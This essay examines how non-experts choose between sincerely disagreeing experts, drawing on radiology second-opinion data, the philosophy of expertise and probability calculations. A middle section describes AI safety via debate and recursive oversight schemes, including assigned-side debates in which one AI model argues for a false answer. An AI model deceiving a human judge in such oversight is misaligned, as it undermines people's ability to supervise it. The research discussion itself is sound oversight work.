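# How well novices judge between honestly disagreeing experts

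## A novice facing two sincere experts

When two experts disagree, a person who lacks their knowledge may still have to decide which one to believe. Philosophers call this the novice/two-experts problem. Patients face it when a second doctor contradicts the first, and jurors face it when each side in a trial brings its own scientist. AI safety researchers have also worked on it since 2018, because several proposals for supervising AI systems that know more than people do ultimately require a person to choose between two such systems.

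A patient scanned at a local hospital and then referred to a specialist centre may find that two radiologists have reached different conclusions from the same images. In *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* (2016), three specialists in bone and muscle imaging reviewed two years of such referrals to one academic centre. Of the 2,326 CT and MRI examinations that came with an outside report, 610 (26.2%) received a second reading different enough to change the patient's treatment. Among cancer cases the share was 36.3%. Most of the differences were about what an abnormality was rather than whether there was one.

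The patient now has two reports by qualified people and cannot read the scan. A physician interviewed for *Physicians’ Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* said that when opinions diverge "the patient cannot judge who is right". That may be too pessimistic, since one report may be better explained, or one of the doctors may have seen many more tumours, and a patient who notices such things might do a good deal better than chance. Evidence can show how often people in this position pick the right expert and what helps them do so.

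### Novices and experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its usual form. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) defines an expert as someone with an extensive fund of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions there. Knowing more than most people is not enough, since most people may know next to nothing about the field. A reputation for expertise is not enough either, since it may be undeserved. An expert can still make mistakes under this definition, as when a good radiologist who is right about nearly every scan misreads one.

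A novice either has no opinion on the disputed question or has one but does not trust it enough to settle the dispute. Being a novice depends on the question, so a heart surgeon may be a novice about bone tumours. Unlike a novice, a fellow scientist can use their own knowledge to test a colleague's judgment. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

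When two experts contradict each other, a novice cannot believe both, because the two claims cannot both be true. The principle, held by some philosophers, that we may believe what others tell us unless we have a reason not to therefore doesn't help the novice choose. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use instead, from the experts' arguments to their past records, and asked when such evidence justifies a choice. But a justified choice can still be wrong. For example, a patient may have excellent reasons for siding with the more experienced radiologist even though that radiologist is mistaken.

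### Sincere disagreement, assigned sides and deception

Suppose the first radiologist reports a harmless growth, the second reports a malignant tumour, and each argues for the reading they believe. One of them has made a mistake without knowing it. The patient can look for signs of error, such as a feature of the image that one report leaves unexplained. Looking for signs of lying won't help, because both radiologists are sincere.

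Now suppose the hospital tells one radiologist to argue for the harmless growth and the other for the tumour, whatever they think. This is an assigned-side debate. Experimenters like the format because it guarantees a dispute in which they know who is right. For example, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of an AI model a true statement to defend and another copy a false one, then showed the exchange to human judges.

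Sincere disagreement can make the patient's task harder in some ways and easier in others than a staged debate. In a staged debate, the radiologist defending the false reading may know it is false and have to avoid its weak spots, which the patient could notice. The hospital can also stage a debate over a scan that any radiologist would read correctly, whereas sincere disputes probably cluster around the hard scans. Both differences would make the staged debate easier to judge. But when two radiologists disagree sincerely, the better one is more likely to be right, so anything the patient learns about their relative skill is useful. That information does not help if the hospital assigned the sides by lot. A success rate from one setting therefore does not carry over to the other without further argument. Some recent experiments come closer to the sincere case. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges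 Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes an answer and a second model decides for itself whether to agree.

In strategic deception, by contrast, a radiologist believes the growth is harmless but reports a tumour because the clinic earns money from the operation. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI models, defines lying in a common way, as stating what one believes to be false and intending the hearer to accept it. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a lie without reference to the speaker's beliefs, as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no regard for its truth. A patient facing a deceiver does well to ask who profits. That question has some value in sincere disputes too, since money can bias an honest reading, but it will not expose a plain mistake.

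### How to measure the novice's choices

Accuracy on disagreements is the share of questions on which the novice picks the right expert, counting only questions that exactly one of the two experts answers correctly. Choosing between the two answers by coin toss scores 50% on average.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test set by having pairs of AI models answer hard exam questions independently and keeping the 620 cases in which the two disagreed and exactly one was right. In their mathematical model, a judge with no ability at the task picks the right one of two proposed answers with probability one half.

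Questions on which the experts agree should be left out, because including them can make a novice's judgment look much better than it is. Suppose that in the 2,326 examinations both readers were right whenever they agreed, and exactly one was right in each of the 610 disputes. A patient who tossed a coin in every dispute would on average end up with the right reading in 1,716 + 305 = 2,021 cases, or 87%, despite choosing correctly in only half the disputes.

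A score above 50% is not necessarily impressive either. Pathologists later settled the diagnosis in 407 of the disputed examinations, and the second reading was correct in 334 of them, or 82%. *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations* cites similar figures of 83%, 84% and 94% from three earlier studies of other kinds of scan. A patient who always believed the specialist centre would have done about that well. The second reading was wrong in the remaining 73 cases, but the first may have been wrong in some of them too. The strict measure excludes cases where both were wrong, so on that measure the patient's score would be at least 82%. Among the disputes that Jiang and colleagues collected, the stronger adviser was right 60 to 70% of the time. So a novice who listens to both arguments and scores 60% has done better than chance, but perhaps no better than someone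 who simply trusted the adviser with the stronger credentials.

All this requires a right answer that does not come from the disputing experts or from people who would make the same mistakes. Tissue under a microscope is a fairly good standard, but often nothing so firm is available. Herzog, Elgort and colleagues (2017), in *Variability in diagnostic error rates of 10 MRI centers*, sent one woman with back pain to ten centres for the same spine scan within three weeks. The centres reported 49 distinct findings, and according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Diagnostic variability, error rates high in lumbar spine MRI examinations*, none appeared in all ten reports. The study judged errors against the joint opinion of two spine radiologists, as Becker's Spine Review's *What happened when 10 MRI centers took images of a patient’s spine* explains. The two may well have been right, but a patient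 who matched their verdict would have shown only that she agreed with two more experts, which is weaker than showing that she had found the truth.

Sometimes the right answer remains unknown in the cases where one expert's view prevailed. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, followed 815 women whose screening mammograms at one unit had produced discordant results. Consensus meetings recalled 312 of them for further assessment, which found 40 cancers. The other 503 returned to routine screening, so only a cancer found later could show that the decision not to recall them was wrong.

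### Trust, persuasion and confidence

Many studies of people and experts measure something close to accuracy, most often trust, rather than accuracy itself. In *How socioeconomically disadvantaged people access, understand, appraise, and apply health information*, patients whose doctors had contradicted each other tended to side with their own general practitioner. One had been with the same doctor for more than 14 years and said "I trust her most because she knows everything". Siding with a familiar doctor may be sensible, but the interviews didn't measure how often that doctor was right.

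Persuasion can move a novice toward the right answer or away from it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. With AI models as judges, more persuasive consultants lowered the judges' accuracy, while more persuasive debaters, who faced an opponent able to reply, raised it.

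Researchers need to measure confidence separately from accuracy, because a patient can leave a second consultation much surer than before but no more likely to be right. Confidence is useful when it is calibrated, meaning that people who state 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for a choice and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, before and after the debate. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting figure is below the 50% expected from chance, a reminder that people outside a field often have hunches about it that can mislead them.

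### AI safety via debate

Developers train AI systems partly by having people judge their answers, which stops working when the answers are too hard for people to judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two systems debate each other. Both systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and each system learns whatever behavior helps it win.

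"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a traveller judging a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one line of argument from a huge tree of possible ones, but because each side looks for the other's weakest point, the outcome of that line is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who could not assess a professional's moves at the board game Go can count the score at the end.

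The proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues support this claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. They replace the human with a fast algorithm H that checks a statement *q*.

- Alone, H can decide the problems in the class P, which a computer can solve quickly.
- If one agent may supply evidence *x*, the question becomes whether there is an *x* for which H(*q*, *x*) accepts. This gives NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check.
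- If an opponent may answer with an objection *y*, the question is ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*): is there an *x* that survives every *y*?
- If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous number, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob identifies a false one. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge tests. The judge can therefore check a count far too long to repeat by doing some addition and testing one number.

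The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and, more problematically, a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues wrote that whether real people judge well enough is an empirical question. One of their worries was belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement accompanying the paper, compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses and acknowledged that humans might judge poorly even after the debaters had narrowed their dispute to the simplest facts.

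The paper's own experiment used an image classifier as the judge instead of a human. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to the classifier, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from the debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The debaters could see something the judge could not, and this information gap stood in for an ability gap, in which the judge sees the same material but is less able to interpret it. The patient with the scan faces an ability gap, as would most people who supervise a highly capable AI.

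In the experiment, the researchers also assigned the sides, including a liar, to test whether honesty wins. In the proposal's full game, both systems choose what to argue for and may even give the same answer. If they give different answers because each believes its own, the judge faces a sincere disagreement.

### Recursive oversight

Recursive oversight means supervising a hard task by splitting it into smaller judgments that people can make with help from AI. In amplification, an approach closely related to debate, a person who cannot answer a question breaks it into subquestions, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the results into a full answer. The system then trains on that full answer and can help with harder questions.

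Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, apply the idea to evaluation. Suppose an AI system writes a fantasy novel. Reading the whole book takes too long, so helper systems summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and a person uses their work to grade the novel. People have already trained the helpers on these simpler tasks, and the system that wrote the novel may later help to evaluate something harder. In a variant from *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judge a critique of a critique when the original answer is too hard for them to judge directly. Leike and colleagues did not know whether small mistakes by the helpers would grow from one level to the next. It has also been unclear from the start which tasks can usefully be split at all, and this remains open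 according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026).

These schemes look less like a courtroom than debate does, but the person still has to choose between conflicting claims. Leike and colleagues suggest that one system propose how to divide up an evaluation while another points out what the division omits. If the first replies that nothing is missing, the person has to decide which one to believe. The same happens when a critic finds an error in a proof and a second critic finds an error in the criticism. Each scheme is meant to make that choice easier than the original question, and it works only if the person chooses correctly often enough.

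### Why honest mistakes matter

Much of the concern about AI advisers is about deception. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty, where a system states something it believes is false, from incompetence, where it states a falsehood it believes is true. *The MASK Benchmark* measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. A sincerely mistaken model passes the honesty test, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

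Irving and colleagues wrote that honest ignorance in a debate is fine but successful lies could be disastrous. A sincere mistake that convinces the judge falls between the two, and it can do as much harm as a lie. A patient whose radiologist honestly mistakes a tumour for a harmless growth still goes untreated. Removing deception would therefore solve only part of the judge's problem. Jiang and colleagues assume that their AI advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably, yet they still had 620 disputes to study, and in each one an adviser was wrong.

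## What philosophers say a novice can go on

A patient with conflicting reports from two radiologists cannot repeat their work and may not understand their reasons. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) thought that everyone is in this position most of the time. Nobody can gather the evidence for more than a fraction of what they believe, and some of it would stay out of reach even with unlimited time. Hardwig, who had struggled with first-year calculus, believed that relativity physics is correct although he could not read the books that support it. He thought such beliefs could still be rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons. He also thought that people who insist on working everything out for themselves end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Experts also defer to one another. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with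 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

This defence of deference covers a single expert, or several who agree. Hardwig granted that when experts disagree, a layperson has no method for deciding between them. He thought the layperson should then suspend belief or, if that is impossible, choose on some admittedly nonrational basis. He allowed that a layperson may discount an expert who is biased or lying, and may follow the better expert if there is some way to rank the two. But sometimes the best experts disagree with each other. His only firm advice to a patient whose doctors contradict each other was not to attempt her own diagnosis.

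Goldman notes that Hardwig, in a later article, described a layperson's trust as at least partly blind. "Blind" describes the layperson's reasons, not their success, so a patient who trusts blindly may still have picked the right radiologist. Hardwig also held that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert claims. On his view, the case for a tumour is no stronger after the patient learns that a good radiologist sees one. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues against this thesis. Whether her reasons count as evidence makes little difference to a patient who simply wants to be right. If careful radiologists are right more often than careless ones, she improves her odds by finding out which of the two was careful.

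### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman replied that trust need not be blind, because a novice can learn a good deal about two experts without learning their subject. He listed five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the rival's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two by people who know the field, including degrees and other credentials
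- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

The arguments are the hardest of these to use. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice cannot tell from their own knowledge whether it is true. Some esoteric statements contain words the novice doesn't know. Others are easy to understand, but the novice still can't check them, such as a radiologist's remark that a shadow has grown since the last scan. An exoteric statement lies outside the field, and a novice may be able to check it. The date of the last scan is exoteric, since the patient was there.

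Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, so they seldom give a novice what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification. This requires the novice to be justified in believing an argument's premises and in thinking that they support its conclusion. The patient has neither justification if one radiologist calls a feature of the image decisive and the other calls it irrelevant.

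Indirect argumentative justification comes from how the experts argue. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never rebuts hers. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but can see who offered them. Goldman thinks the novice may reasonably take this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more about the question. The novice then infers that this expert's conclusion is probably right. Either step can fail, because the expert who answers everything may just be the better debater, and the more knowledgeable expert may be wrong this time.

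Goldman gave less weight to the speed and smoothness of the replies. Quick answers may mean that an expert has already thought about the objections, but a well-coached witness can answer quickly too.

Goldman had more hope for track records, although a novice who cannot judge answers in a field seems unable to judge past answers either. His solution is that a statement only experts can judge at one time ("esoteric") can later become one that anyone can check ("exoteric"). In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day, anyone in the city will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about engines can see that a car runs again after a mechanic repairs it. Such successes are the strongest evidence of expertise when a lucky guess is unlikely, as when a doctor finds the one medicine among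 thousands that works.

A few experts with proven records can then vouch for others, including the people they train. Credentials and colleagues' agreement therefore carry more weight if they trace back to someone whose success outsiders could see. Goldman still called his conclusion "decidedly mixed", partly because novices can seldom get the records they need. A juror, for instance, cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right.

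### The five sources when both experts are sincere

In Goldman's simplest case for looking at interests, two people contradict each other and exactly one of them has a reason to lie. When both experts are sincere, interests matter only as a cause of honest bias, but that bias can still be important. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Many of the company-funded researchers may have believed what they wrote. A novice would be right to notice who funded a report, although the comparison doesn't show which reports were wrong.

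A novice can choose between two experts on this basis only if their conflicts of interest differ. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that climate sceptics and climate scientists accuse each other of being swayed by money. Levy does not think the two groups are equally compromised, but many scientists do depend on grants, most care about prestige, and an outsider will struggle to say how much this distorts their work. When two salaried radiologists disagree, there may be no conflict of interest for the patient to find.

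Credentials have a similar limit. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, ranks people in eight levels of expertise. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by science graduates and then scientists with doctorates in other fields. The top three levels are active researchers in the field, researchers whose findings other experts build on, and the field's leaders. The higher the level, the more weight a person's testimony deserves. The ranking helps when a hospital director with no research on the question contradicts someone who has studied it for years. It also helped with the referred scans, where the specialist centre was usually right. It doesn't help a novice choose between two specialists from the same centre. Levy adds that in long-running disputes both sides usually have people with excellent credentials.

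The agreement of other experts counts for more if they reached their opinions independently, but Levy doubts that an outsider can tell whether they did. Scientists have to rely on one another, and it takes knowledge of a field to judge how much reliance is healthy there.

Novices often cannot use track records because they cannot see whether an expert was right. Levy observes that a driver can see that new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. In some fields even the experts cannot agree on who was right. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 additional suicides in Europe and North America and to more than 250,000 additional cancer deaths in OECD countries, yet other evidence indicates that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. Economists and epidemiologists who disagreed about the harm done by COVID-19 lockdowns therefore had no agreed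 record to appeal to. Levy also suspects that disputes with a clear record get settled early, so the ones left for novices to judge are those without one. Track records are more promising for the radiologists, because tissue samples can show who was right, but someone would have to compile each radiologist's results before a patient could use them.

The novice is left with the experts' arguments. Sincere experts with similar training will usually have a reply to each other's arguments, so the one-sided debate Goldman imagined may be rare. An expert who does fail to reply may just be slow or nervous.

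Grundmann's *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* gives a real example from German television. In January 2019 two professors, the lung specialist Dieter Köhler and the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann, argued on a talk show about whether nitrogen oxides in city air are harmful near the legal limit of 40 micrograms per cubic metre. Köhler had claimed that smokers inhale concentrations a million times higher and would be dead within months if the official view were correct. He was quick and had common sense on his side, while Wichmann replied awkwardly with figures and references to studies. Press reports the next day described a baffled audience and a slight advantage for Köhler.

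But Wichmann had done research on nitrogen oxides and Köhler had not, and the great majority of specialists agreed with Wichmann. Viewers could have found this out on Wikipedia. Grundmann concludes that laypeople should give almost no weight to performance in debate and should look for a consensus among working scientists. The example shows how a good performance can favour the less qualified speaker, although nobody measured which speaker the viewers believed. Grundmann's advice also would not have told viewers whom to believe if Wichmann's colleagues had been evenly split.

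### Levy's objection

Levy concludes from such difficulties that novices who settle a dispute by applying Goldman's criteria in depth are doing much the same thing as epistemic trespassers, but with less training. Epistemic trespassers are experts who judge a question in someone else's field, as when a specialist in the evolution of viruses decides whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. They are usually unreliable, even though they are clever and well trained. To apply the criteria in depth, novices have to decide whether a rebuttal really answers the objection, or whether a source of funding really distorts research, and those are questions for experts.

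Levy does not deny that people use the criteria, or that they can gain knowledge by trusting experts, but he claims that the criteria extend trust people already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust a professor from one of them, and someone who trusts a dissident institute will trust its fellows. Both have checked credentials. If the second person is wrong, it is because they trusted the wrong institution to begin with, and checking more carefully would not help. Levy would rather change the environment, for example by giving reliable news sources a wider reach, than teach novices to choose between experts.

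He also argues that if honest experts cannot agree, the question must be hard for them, so a novice has little hope of settling it. This is plausible for a question that has divided a field for decades, but it does not hold as a general rule. Two experts may disagree because one of them was tired or had seen fewer tumours. The question may then be easy for most specialists, and a novice who can tell which expert is more likely to have made a mistake can do well. Relying on the specialist centre is an extension of trust, as Levy would say, but a patient who did so would usually have been right without understanding the scans.

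The novice also has an easier job than the experts had. Levy concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one, since the novice can build on whatever the experts agree about. If both radiologists say that the edge of the growth matters most, the patient knows to ask each of them about the edge. Levy's main examples, such as climate change and vaccines, are public controversies that have lasted for years, some because interested parties work to keep them going. These examples leave out disputes that a second look would settle.

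### More hopeful positions

Anderson is more optimistic about what laypeople can do. She argues that a person with a high school education and a web browser can judge whom to believe about climate change by assessing the speakers' expertise, their honesty, and whether they respond to criticism from other researchers. One warning sign is "dialogic irrationality," her term for repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without answering the refutation. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A paleontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the other person just repeats the claim. A layperson who knows nothing about fossils can see that this doesn't answer the paleontologist.

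Anderson's sign is narrower than Goldman's, and a speaker's style is less likely to produce it by accident, because it depends on what the speaker fails to address and not on how well they speak. But an expert can easily avoid showing it. Anderson says that if the sceptic had replied that two of the fossils were reptiles, the layperson could not have faulted the form of the reply, although its content would have been false. A sincere expert will nearly always address an objection at least that directly.

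Anderson can also rely on a consensus about climate change. She cites a survey in which 75% of scientific papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and none rejected it. Before a consensus exists, she advises suspending judgment, which is close to what Hardwig recommended. Levy and Savulescu (2020), in *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*, likewise ask laypeople to defer on settled science but not on questions such as the best response to the new coronavirus, where epidemiologists' forecasts differed widely. So these writers are most confident when a few dissenters oppose a whole field. They offer much less help to someone facing two honest specialists whose field is divided, and a patient who has to decide about an operation cannot suspend judgment for long.

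The philosopher Johnny Brennan is optimistic, but with more reservations. His 2020 proposal, as Levy describes it, is that novices should examine how they judge experts, and that this can teach them to choose better. A patient might notice that she prefers the second radiologist mainly because his report is less frightening. Brennan admits that some facts about experts will remain hard to see. The physicist William Happer denies that humans are changing the climate. Brennan considers him a trespasser in climate science, but asks how a novice could know that. Levy thinks the case is even harder because climate science draws on physics.

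Whether novices need such instruction depends partly on what they already do. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) reports that nobody has yet systematically studied how novices choose the experts they trust. It draws instead on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's review of research on how people evaluate messages in general. According to Mercier, people consider whether a source has been right before, what the majority thinks, and whether the source has a reason to be careful. These habits resemble several of Goldman's criteria, which supports Levy's view that most people apply them without being told. People also tend to accept messages that fit what they already believe, which would have favoured Köhler's argument about smokers.

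### What experiments could show

Most of these philosophers ask when a choice is justified, so their views must be translated into predictions about how often novices choose correctly before they can be tested. On the most pessimistic reading, Hardwig's and Levy's views imply that novices who hear two sincere, equally qualified experts will choose correctly about half the time. Ribeiro, in *No Need to Toss a Coin*, describes legal sceptics who think non-experts can never reach justified conclusions about conflicting expert testimony. If novices score well above 50% on such disputes when the experts' credentials are hidden, something in the arguments must be helping them.

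Goldman's idea of indirect justification implies that novices should judge better after an exchange between the experts than after two separate statements, because only an exchange shows whether each expert can answer the other's objections. This advantage should remain even when the novices cannot assess any of the technical claims. A researcher could test this by giving them only a list of each expert's objections, marked to show which ones the other expert answered. Levy and Grundmann would expect delivery to matter more. If they are right, coaching the mistaken expert in delivery should make novices less accurate, and rewriting both experts' words in the same plain style should change many of the novices' choices.

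If novices rely on direct justification, they should do best when a dispute depends on something they can check, such as a sum or a quotation. They should gain little from the arguments when the decisive step takes specialist knowledge to assess. Credentials and track records should make novices more accurate only when one expert is more skilled than the other and these signs reflect the difference.

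Anderson's and Brennan's arguments suggest that people who learn what to look for will choose better than people who don't, whereas Levy expects such lessons to achieve little. A test of this would have to use sincere disputes, since learning to spot a misquoted opponent or an undisclosed payment would not help people judge when an expert is honestly mistaken. Researchers could also test Levy's point about hard questions by measuring each question's difficulty as the share of other experts who answer it correctly, then checking whether novices' accuracy falls toward 50% as that share falls.

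## How often a well-informed novice could be right

A short calculation shows how much track records can help a novice when one expert is more accurate than the other. Suppose two radiologists disagree, and their patient knows exactly how often each has been right but cannot understand either report. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) compares using other people's beliefs in this way to reading a thermometer, which may be more or less reliable.

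### The two-expert formula

Suppose two radiologists read scans to judge whether a growth is malignant or harmless. The first is right on 90% of scans and the second on 80%, and their errors are independent, meaning that the second is just as likely to misread a scan whether or not the first has misread it. Out of 100 scans, the first is right on 90, and the second gets 18 of those wrong. The first is wrong on the other 10, and the second gets 8 of those right. So they disagree on 26 scans, and the first is right on 18 of them, or 69%.

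If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, the chance that expert 1 is right, given that the two disagree, is

p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)].

When a question has more than two possible answers, experts who disagree may both be wrong. The formula still holds for disputes in which exactly one of them is right.

When two equally accurate experts disagree, a novice who knows only their track records has a 50% chance of picking the right one, however accurate they are. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett works out the opposite case, in which two students who are each right five times in six independently reach the same answer. That answer has a 25/26 chance of being right, or about 96%.

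The same gap in accuracy matters more when both experts are very good. If one expert is right 99% of the time and the other 89%, the better one is right in 92% of their disputes. With accuracies of 60% and 50%, that falls to 60%. This is because the better expert's odds of being right in a dispute are that expert's usual odds divided by the other's. For example, a radiologist who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and one who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives 9 to 4 in favour of the first, which is 9 chances in 13, or 69%.

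### When the novice's own judgment helps

Suppose the patient also reads both reports and forms an impression of who is right, and that this impression is correct in 60% of disputes, whichever radiologist is right. Its odds are then 3 to 2. If it favours the first radiologist, the combined odds are 27 to 8, and she should be 77% confident in that radiologist's reading. If it favours the second, the odds that the first is right fall to 3 to 2, or 60%. She should choose the first radiologist either way, so her accuracy stays at 69%. Her impression changes only how confident she should be, which might still help her decide whether to seek another opinion. If she followed it instead of the records, her accuracy would fall to 60%.

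Her impression should change her choice only if it is right more than 69% of the time. If it is right 75% of the time, she should always follow it, and she would be right equally often. The records would then affect only her confidence. When the radiologists are equally accurate, following any impression better than chance makes her right more often.

This threshold applies to each impression separately, not to the patient's average. Suppose that in one dispute out of five the patient notices something telling, such as a report that describes the wrong knee, and is then right 90% of the time. In the other four she can only guess. Her impressions are right 58% of the time overall, but if she follows them only when she has noticed something telling, and otherwise relies on the records, she is right 73% of the time.

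### A third opinion

Suppose a third, independent radiologist is right 85% of the time, which is odds of 17 to 3. If the third agrees with the first, the first has a 93% chance of being right. If the third agrees with the second, the second has a 72% chance of being right. The patient should therefore follow the majority in both cases, and she will be right in 85% of disputes.

The third opinion can overturn the first radiologist's only because it is right more than 69% of the time, the same threshold as for the patient's own impression. A majority does not always win, because if the first radiologist were right on 99% of scans, the first radiologist's reading would be correct 81% of the time even when both other opinions opposed it. Mulligan's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* gives the general rule for any number of people of unequal ability. For each opinion, one estimates how likely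 the person would be to hold it if the claim were true and if it were false.

### Which expert says what

The calculation above ignored what each radiologist reports. Suppose only 10% of such growths are malignant, and each radiologist is as accurate on malignant growths as on harmless ones. If the better radiologist calls a growth malignant and the other calls it harmless, the odds that it is malignant are 1 to 9 multiplied by 9 to 4, or 1 to 4. The weaker radiologist is then right 80% of the time. If the reports are reversed, the better radiologist is right 95% of the time. The figure of 69% is an average over both kinds of dispute.

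A patient who knew only that most growths are harmless, and always believed the reassuring report, would be right in 90% of these disputes but would miss every disputed tumour. Accuracy counts a missed tumour and a false alarm equally, so a high score does not always mean a sensible policy.

Experts may also be more reliable when they give one answer than when they give the other. In *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, Lahno (2014) imagines three equally good observers watching for sharks around an island. There is a 10% chance that sharks are present. If they are, each observer has a 5% chance of seeing a fin, and if they are not, nobody sees one. So if one observer reports a fin and the other two report nothing, there are certainly sharks, although the majority saw none. With only two observers, each is still right about 90% of the time, but when they disagree, the one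 who saw a fin is always right. A patient whose radiologists disagree might reasonably ask whether one saw something that the other missed.

### Hard questions

Real experts' errors are rarely independent, since some questions are harder than others for everyone. Suppose two radiologists read 200 easy scans and 100 hard ones. The first is right on all the easy scans and 70% of the hard ones, and the second is right on 90% of the easy scans and 60% of the hard ones. Their overall accuracies are still 90% and 80%. They disagree on 20 easy scans, all of which the first gets right, and on 46 hard ones, of which the first gets 28 right.

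Hard scans are a third of the total but 70% of the disputes, so a disagreement is a sign that the question is hard. The better radiologist is right in 73% of all disputes but only 61% of the hard ones. The overall figure is slightly higher than the formula gives because it includes easy scans that the second radiologist misread through a lapse. The patient's chance of being right therefore depends on which disputes she sees. If the hospital settles the easy ones itself, she sees only the hard ones, and records based on routine scans will make her too confident in the better radiologist.

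In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) see a tension between assuming that people judge independently and assuming that they judge competently. The example of the two radiologists shows how this can arise. Their errors may well be independent among scans of equal difficulty, but they are less accurate on the hard scans than their records suggest, and on some scans both may do worse than chance.

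### Shared errors

Experts can also make the same mistakes because they have learned the same things or seen the same evidence. In one of Barnett's examples, a teacher explains some topics clearly and others badly, so the students tend to get the same problems wrong without copying from one another. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that jurors and the members of many expert panels are not independent because they all rely on the same evidence. The same applies to two radiologists looking at one blurred image.

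The table compares independent errors with errors that are mostly shared. In both columns, one radiologist is right on 90% of scans and the other on 80%.

| Out of 100 scans | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the first right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the second right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| First right when they disagree | 69% | 86% |

A patient who always sides with the first radiologist ends up with 10 wrong readings out of 100 in both columns, even though she does better on disagreements when errors are mostly shared. When errors are independent, 8 of those 10 occur in disputes, where she could correct them by reading the arguments carefully, but when errors are mostly shared, 8 occur where the radiologists agree and she has no warning that anything is wrong.

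But Barnett points out that people with complementary skills may seldom or never make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

### Do followers count?

The third radiologist may have read the second's report before looking at the scan. Goldman considers the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He argues that once a novice has taken the guru's opinion into account, the followers' agreement adds no evidence. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people who all repeat it uncritically gives a listener no more evidence than hearing it from one.

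Goldman proves this with the rule that Mulligan uses. Let X be the leader, Y the follower and H the claim they both believe. Y's agreement multiplies the odds of H by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

A blind follower agrees with X whether or not X is right, so both probabilities are 1 and the follower's agreement does not change the odds that X is right. The same is true of someone who agrees with X 80% of the time, regardless of whether X is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

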